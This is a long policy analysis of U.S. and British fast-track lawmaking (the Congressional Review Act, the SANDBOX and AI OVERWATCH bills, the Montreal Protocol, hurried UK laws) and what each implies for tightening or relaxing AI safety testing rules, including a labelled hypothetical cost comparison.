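The act can also make regulation stricter. In 2020 the EPA under Trump removed federal limits on methane from new oil and gas facilities. Congress disapproved that change in 2021, with three Republicans joining the 52 to 42 majority in the Senate. Because the law treated the 2020 rule as if it had never taken effect, the limits adopted in 2016 returned as soon as President Biden signed the resolution. The EPA would have needed a new round of notice, comment and review to restore them itself.

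This worked because the rule that Congress repealed had itself removed a stricter rule, so the repeal restored the stricter one. The bar on similar rules then protected the methane limits, since the EPA could not simply repeat the relaxation. If an AI agency weakened its testing requirement late in a president's term, Congress could respond the same way. But Congress could at most restore the earlier requirement, which may be useless for testing AI by then.

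In *The Untapped Potential of the Congressional Review Act* (2022), the law professors Jody Freeman and Matthew Stephenson argue that the act could also be used to support regulation. They say an agency could issue a rule disclaiming a power it wants, so that a friendly Congress could disapprove the rule. The disapproval would be a statute, passed by a simple majority in the Senate, that rejected the narrow view of the agency's authority.

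To apply this manoeuvre to AI, the Commerce Department might issue a rule stating that a duty to test models before "release" does not cover models a company uses only internally. Congress would disapprove the rule, and the department would then adopt the broader reading. The manoeuvre needs the president's cooperation at every step. It also leaves a judge to work out what Congress meant by a one-sentence resolution that gives no reasons, and a judge sceptical of agency power could conclude that Congress had rejected the rule without giving the department any new authority.

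Either party could also use the new routes. Jones and Revesz expect that a future Democratic administration might ask GAO about old actions that were never submitted and cancel as many as possible. Some of those would be documents that relaxed earlier requirements.

### When is a new rule "substantially the same"?

The act doesn't define "substantially the same," and for almost 30 years no court did either. Agencies and Congress worked out its meaning themselves. In 2017 Congress cancelled a Labor Department rule on when states could drug-test people claiming unemployment benefits. In 2019 the department issued a new rule that gave states more flexibility. The department explained why this rule was not substantially the same as the old one, and Congress did not object.

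The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave the first judicial interpretation in August 2025, in *Ohio Telecom Association v. FCC*. In 2016 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had issued a broad privacy order that, among other things, required telecommunications companies to notify customers about data breaches. Congress cancelled the whole order in 2017. In 2024 the FCC issued a new order that dealt only with breach notification, and telecom companies argued that the Congressional Review Act prohibited it.

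The court first held that it could hear the case despite the Congressional Review Act's bar on judicial review, because the FCC had issued the new order under its own rulemaking power and not under the act. Two of the three judges then compared the entire 2016 order with the entire 2024 order and found them different in scope. They reasoned that Congress could have barred new rules resembling "any part" of a cancelled rule but had not done so.

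The majority added that even the orders' data breach sections differed. The 2024 version covered phone services for people with hearing or speech disabilities, gave companies more freedom in how they notified customers, and excused good-faith mistakes in which nobody misused the data.

The dissenting judge pointed out that the act borrows its definition of a rule from the Administrative Procedure Act, which covers "the whole or a part" of an agency statement. On that reading, Congress had disapproved every part of the 2016 order, and the agency could not reissue the breach section with small changes. Otherwise, the judge argued, an agency could evade Congress's disapproval by making minor technical edits.

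Both readings have awkward results. Under the majority's reading, an agency could split a cancelled rule into pieces and reissue them one by one. Under the dissent's, cancelling a long rule because of one bad section could block the agency from reissuing any of its sensible provisions, perhaps even its definitions.

The majority's reading helps agencies, but they cannot rely on it yet. The telecommunications companies asked the full court to rehear the case, and the FCC, by then under new leadership, got a pause while it reviewed the 2024 order. Hart-Curran notes that if the commission changes the order, the court may vacate its decision. Even if the decision stands, other appeals courts would be free to disagree.

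### The case for the wider use

Defenders of the expansion mostly appeal to democratic control. Joe Luppino-Esposito of the Pacific Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group that has lobbied on the act since 2017, told Brugger that agencies should submit far more of their actions to Congress. He sees voting on them as the only way to hold elected officials accountable for the changes. The argument is serious because a land-use plan can decide whether a region has a mining industry, and a company that must obey a guidance document may not care whether lawyers call it a rule.

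But the vote offers only part of the accountability that Luppino-Esposito wants. Members can be held responsible for cancelling a rule, but the act gives them no way to take responsibility for a better one. The carry-over also directs attention to the rules the last administration finished late, whether or not they most deserve a vote. These rules may be important or trivial, and in 2025 they included restrictions on motor vehicles in a single national park.

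Senator Shelley Moore Capito, who chaired the Senate's environment committee, defended the waiver votes on narrower grounds. Asked about the precedent, she said that similar circumstances would be "very, very rare". Brugger published the remark in February 2026. In the same article, James Goodwin of the Center for Progressive Reform, a group that favours stronger regulation, predicted that the exception would grow until it "functionally becomes lawmaking". In June the EPA tried to send Congress four more waivers, and in December the Senate cancelled the two port decisions. So far, events have matched Goodwin's forecast better than Capito's, though Congress still cannot use the act to create a programme, spend money or write a new standard.

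### Two years of vetoes

From January 2027, Democrats will control both chambers while Trump remains president. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Implications of the Midterms for the Congressional Review Act* (2026) suggests that this may change the act's role. Democrats will be able to pass resolutions against the Trump administration's rules, but Trump can veto them, so the likely result is a series of recorded votes and few repeals.

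The carry-over will also give the new Congress another period to consider rules from the last months of 2026, probably including November's rule on remote access to AI chips. The document containing that rule also formally rescinded the Biden administration's licensing framework. If Congress treated the document as one rule and disapproved it, the new restriction would disappear and the old framework might legally revive. Members could not then reject one part and keep the other.

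The larger opportunity for repeal comes in January 2029. If one party then holds the presidency and both chambers, it can cancel rules its opponents issued from about August 2028 onward.

### One disapproval and an AI testing rule

Suppose Congress passes an AI safety statute in 2027 that requires developers to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, and leaves the thresholds and tests to the Commerce Department. The department's first rule covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and tests them on a simple network like the AI Security Institute's The Last Ones. In October 2028 it issues a second rule with a much harder network, a test for models that companies use only internally, and a standard form for reporting incidents. A new president and a new Congress take office in January 2029, and the governing party thinks the internal-use test goes too far.

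The party cannot remove only that test. It can leave the rule alone, wait for the department to revise it through ordinary rulemaking, or cancel all of it. Cancelling the rule on the fast track takes 51 senators, a House majority and the president's signature, and it also removes the harder network and the reporting form, though few members may have objected to either.

The 2027 rule then returns, with its old network. Judging by how quickly models outgrew such ranges in 2026, every frontier model would probably beat it. Developers would still pay to run the test, and regulators would learn almost nothing from the results. Without a 2027 rule to fall back on, the statute would still require testing, but no rule would specify which test. In 2025, Congress similarly cancelled an EPA rule for collecting a charge on methane emissions without repealing the statute that had created the charge.

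Suppose a serious incident in 2031 changes the political mood, and the department wants to act again. Under the Sixth Circuit majority's approach, it could issue the reporting form alone or a new set of tests, because either would differ in scope from the cancelled rule. Under the dissent's approach, a developer could challenge each part separately. The tests might survive, since tests built for the models of 2031 would have little in common with those from 2028. The reporting form would be more vulnerable, because a good form changes little from year to year and the department would have difficulty making a new one different enough. The bar would therefore most restrict the parts of an AI rule that stay useful longest.

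A disapproval aimed at a relaxation would cause similar problems in reverse.

| | Congress cancels a stricter test | Congress cancels a weaker test |
|---|---|---|
| Test that applies next | The earlier, easier one | The earlier, harder one |
| What the bar prevents | A similar tightening | A similar relaxation |
| When the bar does harm | Models become more dangerous | The harder test becomes pointless, or a cheaper one works as well |

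In either case, Congress would have made a permanent decision about a document that might have been useful for only a year. The statute makes an exception if a later law specifically authorises the new rule, but that law would have to pass under regular order.

Drafters of an AI statute can avoid the Congressional Review Act's bar on new rules similar to ones Congress has rejected. If Congress enacts each update itself through a fast-track resolution of approval, there is no agency rule for the act to cancel. If the updates remain agency rules, the statute could exempt them from the act, as the act already exempts the Federal Reserve's rules on monetary policy. Members who want a check on the agency would be reluctant to support that. A narrower exemption would keep the fast vote on disapproval and remove only the bar on similar rules, so that Congress could reject this year's test without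 restricting what the department may require five years later.

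## Choosing whether tightening or relaxing should be easier

The Congressional Review Act has mostly served to remove rules, partly because a one-sentence disapproval can do little else. Anyone drafting a procedure for AI safety rules can treat tightening and relaxing the same, or make one harder through a longer timetable, a larger required majority or a less favourable default. Members of Congress have proposed AI bills that lean each way. The FRONTIER Act leans slightly towards relaxing, since it would let an agency raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The SANDBOX Act leans much further in that direction, while the AI OVERWATCH Act would make relaxing harder.

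### The SANDBOX Act

A regulatory sandbox lets companies try out products without following some of the usual rules. The U.S. Congress' *SANDBOX Act* (2025), a bill from Republican Senator Ted Cruz, would create one for AI across the federal government. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would run it, and companies would ask its director to waive or modify federal rules for them. The bill uses the Congressional Review Act's broad definition of a rule and also covers related guidance, so companies could seek relief from a Commerce Department testing requirement but not from a threshold written into a statute.

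| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The director sends the application to the agency responsible for the rule | 14 days |
| The agency approves or denies it | 90 days, with one possible extension of 30 |
| The director decides an appeal against a denial | 60 days |
| The director gives the company a written agreement | 45 days after approval |
| The waiver lasts | Two years, renewable four times |

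If the agency misses its deadline, the director must presume that it does not object. Suppose the Commerce Department requires developers to test their models on a hardened network, and a developer asks for a waiver. If the department is understaffed and never replies, the developer could get its waiver about five months after applying. The department's head would still have to join the written agreement, but the agreement has to address only the risks the department recorded in its decision. If the department never replied, the agreement would not have to address any.

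An agency that refuses a waiver must explain what harm the waiver could cause, how likely that harm is, and why a partial waiver would not work. The company can then appeal to the director, who can overrule the agency. The director may also apply to waive a rule without a company's request, and would decide the appeal if the agency refused.

The bill's definitions of risk suit ordinary consumer products better than frontier models. A health and safety risk must be "likely" to cause injury, death or serious illness, which might exclude a 1% chance of a catastrophe. The bill defines economic damage as physical harm to a consumer's property, so a cyberattack that emptied bank accounts would apparently not count.

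Consumers could still sue for damages, companies would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours, and every waiver would expire. These protections make a waiver easier to correct than a repeal under the Congressional Review Act, but a waiver could last ten years, which is a long time in AI.

The fast track comes afterwards. Soon after 1 May each year, the director would send Congress a list of rules to repeal or amend. The list would include both rules that agencies had waived and rules they had refused to waive, with an explanation of why each should change. Any member could introduce a resolution of approval covering some or all of the recommendations. Committees would lose control of the resolution after ten legislative days, the House would debate it for two hours, and Congress would have 60 legislative days to finish.

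Almost nothing in this process could tighten a rule. The message to Congress is supposed to cover rules that companies have shown they can safely do without. One clause lets the director recommend any amendment with "a brief rationale", and a director who wanted stricter rules might use it to strengthen an existing one, but could not use it to propose a new one. The programme's four stated purposes are AI development, economic opportunities, jobs and innovation.

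In the Senate, the bill prevents a filibuster of the motion to take up the resolution but sets no limit on debating the resolution itself, so 41 senators could still block the resolution and frustrate the bill's supporters. AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws and bills, lists the act as proposed but not enacted. The bill will expire with the current Congress in January unless it passes first.

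### Thirty days to block a chip sale

The AI OVERWATCH Act is a response to the Trump administration's decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. Earlier that year the administration had banned and then allowed sales of a weaker chip, the H20. Republican Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted Congress to review chip exports as it reviews arms sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025).

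Mast's original version of the U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) would require the Commerce Department to show Congress each licence application at least 30 days before approving the export of advanced AI chips to China, Russia or certain other countries. The department would also have to certify that the buyer would not help those countries' armed forces or intelligence services. Congress could stop the export by enacting a resolution within the 30 days.

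The committee approved a revised version in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2. The revision added an outright ban on exporting the most powerful chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell line, to the same countries.

The procedure for blocking a sale has changed from one version to the next. Mast's original bill used the Senate fast track from a 1976 arms export law, but gave a blocking resolution priority in the House only after a committee had released it. The Senate version, the U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), keeps the 30 days' notice and doubles it in summer, but has no clause on a blocking resolution. Mast then offered the U.S. Congress' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) to the annual defence bill. The amendment restores the resolution but gives it no fast track in either chamber. Without a fast track, Congress would have almost no chance of enacting a resolution within 30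 days.

Rocco reports in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* that the Senate's managers of the defence bill agreed in July to include the act and two other chip bills. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval the three bills needed to join the final package. Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the act would ban Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the package and neither chamber had passed it. The act's prospects are good because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

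### Three hundred resolutions and no blocked sales

Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions to disapprove arms sales since the 1970s, and none has blocked a sale, according to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026). As with base closures, opponents would have to override a veto. They came closest in 1986, when the Senate fell one vote short of overriding President Reagan's veto of a resolution against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia.

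Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, argues that most of Congress's influence over arms sales is informal and comes before the formal notice. The State Department usually shows a proposed sale to the relevant committees 20 to 40 days before that notice. If a committee's chair or senior opposition member objects, the department generally holds the sale back and negotiates. Resolutions that fail can still change a sale, as when Reagan removed Stinger missiles from the Saudi package before the override vote.

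But committee holds have no legal force. In February 2025 the Trump administration ignored one and went ahead with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel. Khawam doubts that a similar custom would develop for chips, because the administration opposes the policy behind the bill.

The act's ban on the strongest chips would be a much firmer barrier than the 30-day review. The Senate version allows no waivers and freezes the technical thresholds until two years after the administration delivers a required AI strategy. Commerce could then change them only after consulting Congress, winning a majority vote of an interagency committee and finding no harm to national security. The freeze prevents Commerce from tightening the thresholds as well as loosening them. Commerce could probably still add chips to the lower tier, which needs licences, because the bill's definition incorporates the department's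 own export control list. It could not remove chips by changing that list, because they would still meet the numerical criteria in the statute.

Khawam would prefer that sales of the strongest chips also be reviewed rather than banned, since a statutory ban can survive "through legislative inertia" after the reasons for it have gone. That is a fair criticism of the ban, but if the record on arms sales is any guide, the review would leave the decision with the president.

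### Lifting sanctions on Russia

In 2017 Congress worried that President Trump would lift sanctions on Russia, so it passed the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act, by 98 votes to 2 in the Senate and 419 to 3 in the House. The president could still impose many new sanctions immediately. But before lifting or waiving certain existing ones, he had to notify Congress and wait 30 days, or 60 in summer, while members considered a resolution of disapproval.

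The important test came in December 2018, when the Treasury announced that it would lift sanctions on the aluminium producer Rusal and two related companies after their main owner, Oleg Deripaska, agreed to give up control. The House voted 362 to 53 to disapprove. The Senate's vote to end debate was 57 to 42, three short of the 60 needed, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in January 2019.

Senators could still filibuster the resolution because the 2017 act, like the SANDBOX Act, limited debate on taking it up but not on the resolution itself. Limiting both debates would probably not have saved the sanctions, since 57 senators were also ten short of overriding a veto. A review period ending in a resolution of disapproval slows a relaxation and makes it public, but it rarely prevents one that the president wants. A drafter who wants to give Congress real control would have to require a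 resolution of approval.

### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, has a procedure that has mostly been used to tighten limits. Countries normally have to ratify a change to a treaty before it binds them, but the protocol makes an exception for production and consumption limits on chemicals it already covers. A country can propose an "adjustment" to these limits six months before a meeting. If the parties try and fail to reach consensus, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the industrialised countries taking part. The new limits normally bind every party six months after formal notification, including those that voted no.

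The parties soon used this procedure. In 1987 industrialised countries had agreed to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases doing most of the damage, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 brought the date forward to 1996. They have adopted their adjustments by consensus, though the possibility of a vote may have discouraged holdouts.

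Adding a new group of chemicals to the Montreal Protocol still requires an amendment and ratification. The parties agreed in 2016 to cover hydrofluorocarbons, but the United States did not ratify that amendment until 2022. An AI statute could likewise allow fast-track changes to existing duties and leave new kinds of duty to the ordinary legislative process.

The wording does not restrict adjustments to tightening, and in 2018 the parties used one to allow a few more remaining uses of another group of chemicals. They have mostly given relief through narrow exemptions with set quantities and end dates, such as those for CFCs in asthma inhalers. These exemptions kept the general limit in place while manufacturers worked on substitutes.

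The protocol had advantages that AI safety rules lack. The scientific evidence kept supporting stricter limits, and fairly few companies made the chemicals and could sell the replacements. With AI, new evidence could show that a test is too weak or pointless.

### The case for making relaxation harder

Some mistaken relaxations can't be undone. If a company publishes a dangerous model's weights after Congress drops a restriction, restoring the restriction won't delete the copies. A later ban also wouldn't bring back chips that had already been exported. FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a statement from an advocacy group that supports the bill, warns that selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision is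 irreversible and better information is coming, waiting has a value of its own.

The economist Mancur Olson gave another reason in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have a little at stake. A developer knows what a test costs it, while the people the test protects may never hear of it. Extra steps before relaxing a rule give those people, or groups acting for them, time to respond. The EU's AI Act is somewhat cautious in this way, since the European Commission must show that removing a use from the high-risk list would not lower the overall level of protection.

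Olson's argument fits the chip dispute only partly. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsors the Senate version, accused Nvidia on 3 December of spending $5 million lobbying against an earlier bill of his. But strict export controls also have wealthy supporters, because American AI developers compete with the Chinese companies that would buy the chips.

### What a hard exit costs

If rules are hard to relax, obsolete ones pile up. In 1974 the Jackson–Vanik amendment denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration, mainly to pressure the Soviet Union. Russia was letting people leave by the early 1990s, and President Clinton found it in full compliance in 1994. Congress did not lift the restriction until 2012, and then only in a law that also imposed new sanctions over human rights. By then its members valued the old rule as something to bargain with.

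AI rules could reach that stage within a few years. As computing gets cheaper, a threshold of 10^26 operations will start to cover universities and start-ups. A fixed compliance cost that a large developer barely notices could keep a small one out of the market, so established companies might lobby to keep an obsolete threshold. Rules can also hinder safety research. Letting only a few employees handle a model's weights helps prevent theft, but it also keeps out academics who want to study how the model fails. If someone invents a safe way to give them access, a slow procedure for changing the rule delays their work.

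Members who are unsure about a new test may accept it if they can drop it next year and refuse if they expect to be stuck with it. Congress will sometimes pass a hard-to-reverse rule by huge margins, as it did with the 2017 sanctions act, but that law bound a president whom many members distrusted on Russia. Companies would have more reason to fight a permanent test from the start. Even an agency that favours strict rules may be reluctant to try one that it cannot easily withdraw.

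### A worked example

Invented numbers make the arguments easier to compare. Suppose a missing safeguard does society 10 units of harm a month and an unneeded one does 2. A fast procedure takes 2 months and a slow one takes 8. Over some period, the law needs to be tightened once and relaxed once.

| Procedure | Cost while waiting to tighten | Cost while waiting to relax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
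| Fast both ways | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| Fast tightening, slow relaxing | 20 | 16 | 36 |
| Slow tightening, fast relaxing | 80 | 4 | 84 |
| Slow both ways | 80 | 16 | 96 |

Fast tightening matters most because it saves 60 units whether relaxing is fast or slow. Fast relaxing saves 12 units, so on these figures alone, a drafter should make both fast.

But a hasty relaxation may be a mistake. Suppose it is one with probability e, each mistake causes a loss of 120, and the slow procedure catches every mistake. The average loss is then 24 + 120e if both tightening and relaxing are fast, compared with 36 if relaxing is slow. Slow relaxing is therefore better when e exceeds 10%.

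That figure changes a great deal when one assumption changes.

| Changed assumption | Slow relaxing is better once e exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| An unneeded safeguard costs 10 a month, as much as a missing one | 50% |
| The slow procedure catches only half the mistakes | 20% |
| The slow procedure takes 4 months and still catches every mistake | About 3% |
| A mistake costs 20 | 60% |
| A mistake costs 1,200 | 1% |
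| The harder exit delays the first rule by two months | About 27% |

The size of the loss from a mistake has the widest effect. At 10 units a month, a loss of 120 equals a year without a needed safeguard. If regulators noticed the mistake immediately, a fast tightening would restore the safeguard in two months and limit the loss to 20. Fast tightening therefore makes fast relaxing safer, as long as somebody notices the problem before serious harm occurs. If the harm is irreversible, the loss may be 1,200 or far more, and even a 1% chance of error justifies the delay.

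The result also depends on whether the extra six months improve the decision. If a proposal spends them waiting in a queue, the slow procedure delays the decision without catching any mistakes. Nobody has a good estimate of e for AI rules, and supporters and opponents of a test would probably choose very different values.

### Which changes deserve the slower route

Whether tightening or relaxing should be easier depends largely on how much harm a mistake would do, so it makes more sense to decide this for each type of provision than for the whole statute. Raising a compute threshold to exempt models that regulators have already tested is fairly easy to reverse, so it can be as fast as tightening. Letting developers publish the weights of their strongest models is hard to reverse, so it should take longer and require a resolution of approval.

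Someone still has to decide whether a change tightens or relaxes the rules, which can be hard. Suppose developers must notify the government of any model that takes over the AI Security Institute's cyber range The Last Ones, and a proposal replaces it with the much harder Zero Energy. This would relax the rule, because models that can beat only the easier range would no longer trigger a notice. The REINS Act would leave a similar judgement largely to the White House. A safer approach is for the statute to list the changes that must go through the slower process, such as removing a test, ending a security duty or exempting a class of models.

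Packages that combine tightenings and relaxations are harder to handle. If one slow-route item slowed the whole package, a reluctant proposer could delay a tightening by adding a minor relaxation to it. If any tightening put the whole package on the fast route, a proposer could hide a major relaxation in it. Voting on each item separately would solve both problems but break up bargains that might win a majority, such as a stricter test in return for a higher threshold. A reasonable compromise is to allow such bargains on the fast route and require a separate vote only for the listed changes.

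## Keeping scrutiny when time is short

Even a separate vote on a risky change doesn't protect anyone if members haven't had time to understand it. An outsider can check whether a change got proper scrutiny by asking five questions. Did anybody take evidence in public, including from opponents of the proposal? How many days did members have between the final text and the vote? Could objections still change the text? Did the proposer publish reasons that answered the objections? Did anybody look for mistakes afterwards and correct them? Hours of floor debate are a weaker measure, because members can debate at length a text that they haven't read and can't change.

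### Britain's inquiry into hurried laws

A British government can rush a bill through Parliament without a statute setting the timetable in advance. The bill goes through its usual stages with shorter gaps between them, and members can still propose amendments. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation* (2009) lists more than 30 such bills from the previous two decades, and one witness put them at under 5% of all bills.

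Several witnesses told the committee that hurried laws were bad. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, called them "invariably bad". But apart from the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, its representative could not name a fast-tracked law that had turned out redundant or unworkable. John McEldowney, a law professor, conceded that it was hard to prove how the amount of scrutiny affects a law's quality.

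Another witness did give an example, a law that Parliament passed in two days in 1998 after a bombing in Omagh, Northern Ireland. It let courts convict people of belonging to a banned organisation on the basis of a senior police officer's opinion. A decade later, the chief prosecutor for England and Wales knew of no prosecution that had used the law. Police in Northern Ireland had never been willing to disclose the intelligence behind such opinions. Parliament might have discovered that problem if it had spent an afternoon questioning prosecutors.

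Bills that move at normal speed can also contain hurried parts. In 2002 ministers added a clause to an asylum bill after the House of Commons had passed it. The clause denied support to destitute people who had not claimed asylum promptly. A parliamentary committee warned that it would almost always breach human rights, but the Commons had less than 15 minutes to debate it. The UK's highest court later found the clause unworkable for essentially the same reason. So an AI statute should count reading time from the last change to the text, however long members have known about the rest of the package.

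The committee accepted that Parliament sometimes must act fast. It recommended that ministers make a statement answering eight questions, including why each part of the bill was urgent, whether outside groups had been able to influence it, and whether existing law was enough. Sir John Chilcot, a retired senior civil servant, admitted to the committee that officials with an urgent bill are tempted to add "one or two things from the back pocket". Asking about each part discourages this. The government agreed to explain and justify its use of fast-tracking, according to the UK Parliament's *Lords Committee welcomes adoption of recommendations* (2010).

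Fast-tracking continued even after governments had to give reasons for it. In 2019 the committee called the routine fast-tracking of Northern Ireland laws "constitutionally unacceptable" (Scottish Legal News' *Lords committee regrets ‘constitutionally unacceptable’ fast-tracking of Northern Ireland legislation*). It worried less about the 2017 bill that authorised Britain's notice to leave the European Union, because that bill was short and simple (Wired-Gov's *Fast-tracking of Brexit Bill should not set a precedent* (2017)). This is a reason to limit AI updates to little more than two numbers and a test.

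Many of the British bills responded to sudden events. Everyone would know the date of a scheduled AI update a year ahead, so outside experts could prepare for it. The British evidence is therefore a better guide to emergency updates than to routine ones.

### The Dangerous Dogs Act

On 18 May 1991 a pit bull terrier savaged a six-year-old girl. The Home Secretary, Kenneth Baker, introduced a bill in June, and the Commons passed it in a single sitting timetabled to run until four in the morning. Ministers called this the "equivalent of two full days". The Act banned the breeding and sale of four types of dog. Officers could seize any dog that looked like one of them, and the owner had to prove that it wasn't.

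Allcock and Campbell, in *The UK Dangerous Dogs Act*, examined 99 appeal and High Court cases from 1992 to 2019. Courts had ordered dogs to be destroyed that had shown no aggression, in one case because the owner's insurance had briefly lapsed. Allcock and Campbell also cite a 1996 study at a Scottish emergency department, which found no fall in bites after the Act. Alsatians and mongrels, which the Act did not ban, accounted for the most bites. Parliament took six years to let courts spare harmless banned dogs, and 23 to extend the Act's rules on out-of-control dogs to all private property in England and Wales.

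Some researchers doubt that the Act deserves its reputation. Baldwin, Hood and Rothstein (2000), in *Assessing the Dangerous Dogs Act*, evaluated it with methods from the government's task force on better regulation. Critics often quote the article's opening line, which calls the Act a "cardinal example" of poor regulation. But Spark (2013), in *Striking the balance*, notes that the article later suggests the Act is "not the universal failure it is often portrayed to be". Spark is a critic of the Act, which makes this concession more credible. Baker told the Lords inquiry that the Act had worked well until later amendments let owners argue endlessly in court.

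Haste explains only some of the Act's faults. The Home Office had consulted on dog control the year before, and the House of Lords passed the bill after considering it at the normal pace. Later governments had decades to drop the ban on particular types and kept it. According to Weir's *Dangerous Dogs* (2024), Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced in September 2023 that he would add another type to the ban. Ministers kept choosing this policy when they had time to reconsider it, so extra weeks in 1991 would probably not have changed it.

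They might have improved the drafting. The Act covered any dog "of the type known as the pit bull terrier", and even staff at dog shelters have trouble identifying one. Ruth Fox of the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, blamed poor drafting for many of the court cases. An AI rule for "models with dangerous hacking ability" would cause similar disputes if it named no test and left developers to prove that the rule didn't cover their models.

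### Hearings and debate before a repeal

The US Congress can cancel a rule under the Congressional Review Act without holding a hearing or a committee drafting session. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Bringing Out the Worst in Congress* (2025) analyses the first 16 repeals of 2025. The resolutions spent an average of 82 days in Congress, and the quickest took 39. The agencies had spent an average of 1,411 days on each rule and received 240,596 public comments in total. An earlier count by the center found that the average repeal in 2017 took 38 days.

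One of the 2025 repeals cancelled a rule on overdraft fees at very large banks. The rule had taken almost 13 years and drawn more than 48,000 comments. The House allowed one hour of general debate on the repeal and no amendments, according to a summary by the House Rules Committee Democrats.

The Center wants Congress to abolish the act, and its comparison is somewhat unfair. Writing a rule takes longer than deciding whether to keep it, and members can read the record the agency has already compiled. But the 82 days run from introduction to signature, and a resolution may spend most of that time waiting.

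The House usually limits floor amendments to ordinary bills too. Congress.wiki's *House Special Rules* (2026), an unofficial tally, covers the resolutions that set the terms of debate for each bill. Of the 34 it had classified in the current Congress, 31 tightly limited floor amendments. A fast track that bans amendments therefore takes little away from most representatives, and senators lose more.

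The land-use plans that Congress cancelled had much more public discussion than their repeals. The Regulatory Review's *Misusing the Congressional Review Act as a Tool for Land Management Policy*, by the Center's Federico Holm (May 2026), counts more than 100 public meetings and tens of thousands of comments on five plans in Alaska, Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming. (Jones and Revesz, also in The Regulatory Review, count six cancelled plans.) The Bureau of Land Management had worked with at least 15 tribes, 12 state agencies and more than 35 counties and conservation districts. Congress then voted to repeal the plans, largely along party lines and without consulting the public.

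Supporters of the repeals reply that the bureau held meetings without listening. *The Congressional Review Act* (2026), an article defending the repeals, says that the bureau adopted the North Dakota plan without the changes that the state and its members of Congress had requested. An agency is entitled to refuse such requests, but counting meetings shows only that people could speak, not whether anyone answered them. An AI commission should publish the main objections it received and, for each, explain what it changed or why it changed nothing.

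### Deliberating before the vote

A short final debate is less worrying if someone has already examined the proposal carefully in public. An agency can take comments, a commission can hold hearings, and a congressional committee can rehearse amendments on a draft. The mechanisms covered so far have had mixed success in providing this scrutiny.

| Mechanism | Work before the final vote | Could that work change the text? | Main weakness |
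|---|---|---|---|
| Base closures | Public hearings, site visits, audited data | Yes, and it often did | Poor cost estimates in 2005 |
| Trade agreements | Consultation and usually a mock markup | Only if the president agreed | Congress could skip the mock markup, and did for the USMCA |
| Repeal of an agency rule | Comments and analysis while the agency wrote the rule | Yes, until the rule was final | The law requires no study of the repeal itself |
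| British emergency bills | Sometimes a quick consultation | Yes, and members could also offer amendments | Often too little time to use either |

Consultation can work within weeks. In 2008 Britain's highest court restricted the use of anonymous witnesses, which put convictions for serious crimes at risk. Parliament passed a new law about six weeks later. The government consulted the Law Society, which thought it had influenced the text and called the process "an ideal model". Others were less impressed because the Commons debated the bill for only six hours.

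Earlier scrutiny of a proposal can justify approving it quickly. Rejecting a proposal quickly is also fairly safe, because the present rule continues and people already know how it works. The case for a fast vote is much weaker when Congress repeals a rule that has been in force for years, as it did with some of the land plans. The agency's hearings had supported the rule Congress was ending, and nobody had to examine what would replace it. A resolution of approval for each AI update would keep more of the earlier scrutiny than a fast repeal would.

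Commissioners also know more about the subject than the members who vote. They may spend months on a test that a senator first hears about in the final week. The hearings help that senator only if someone summarizes them in a document short enough to read.

### Evidence that ages, and evidence that companies hold

Another month of study does little harm for most laws, but evidence about AI becomes less useful while members study it. If the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, it grows by more than half in 90 days. It would grow about 14-fold over the 18 months that a whole base closure decision could take. The institute's April 2026 results for Claude Mythos Preview were out of date by May.

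A drafter can reduce this problem by settling the method early and updating the results late. The commission would first decide which test to use and what score should trigger a duty. Shortly before the vote, the government's testers would run that test on the newest models and publish the scores. If every model now passed, members would know that the proposal was already obsolete.

The developers hold much of the other evidence, including internal test results and the cost of running each test. Legislators have faced a similar difficulty with secret intelligence, which they could not examine themselves. Steven Durno of the Law Society warned the House of Lords Constitution Committee that legislators could be "bounced into taking legislative action" when they had no way to test the arguments. Some secrecy about AI tests is reasonable, because a full account of a successful attack could help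 criminals, and a developer could train its next model to pass a published test.

One useful model is Britain's 2001 anti-terrorism law, which provided for a review by a committee of privy counsellors, senior figures whom the government can brief in confidence. For AI, GAO's auditors could examine the companies' full test results and publish a summary of who ran each test and what the auditors could not see. Members should give less weight to a result that only the developer has checked.

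Few legislators have staff who could check such results. In 1995, Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on technical questions. Outside groups can help, but the legal group JUSTICE told the Lords inquiry that organisations like it often cover several bills at once, so a rushed bill also reduces the scrutiny they can give to the others. Fixed dates for updating AI safety rules would let GAO and outside experts reserve time for the work.

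### Five safeguards and what they cost

The day counts in this table are plausible choices for a narrow update, rather than measured costs.

| Safeguard | Days added before the vote | Cost after the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Published evidence file, open to public response | 21 | None |
| Minimum reading time for the final text | 14 | None |
| One permitted alternative text | 0, if it is due halfway through the reading time | None |
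| Sunset clause | 0 | Another vote |
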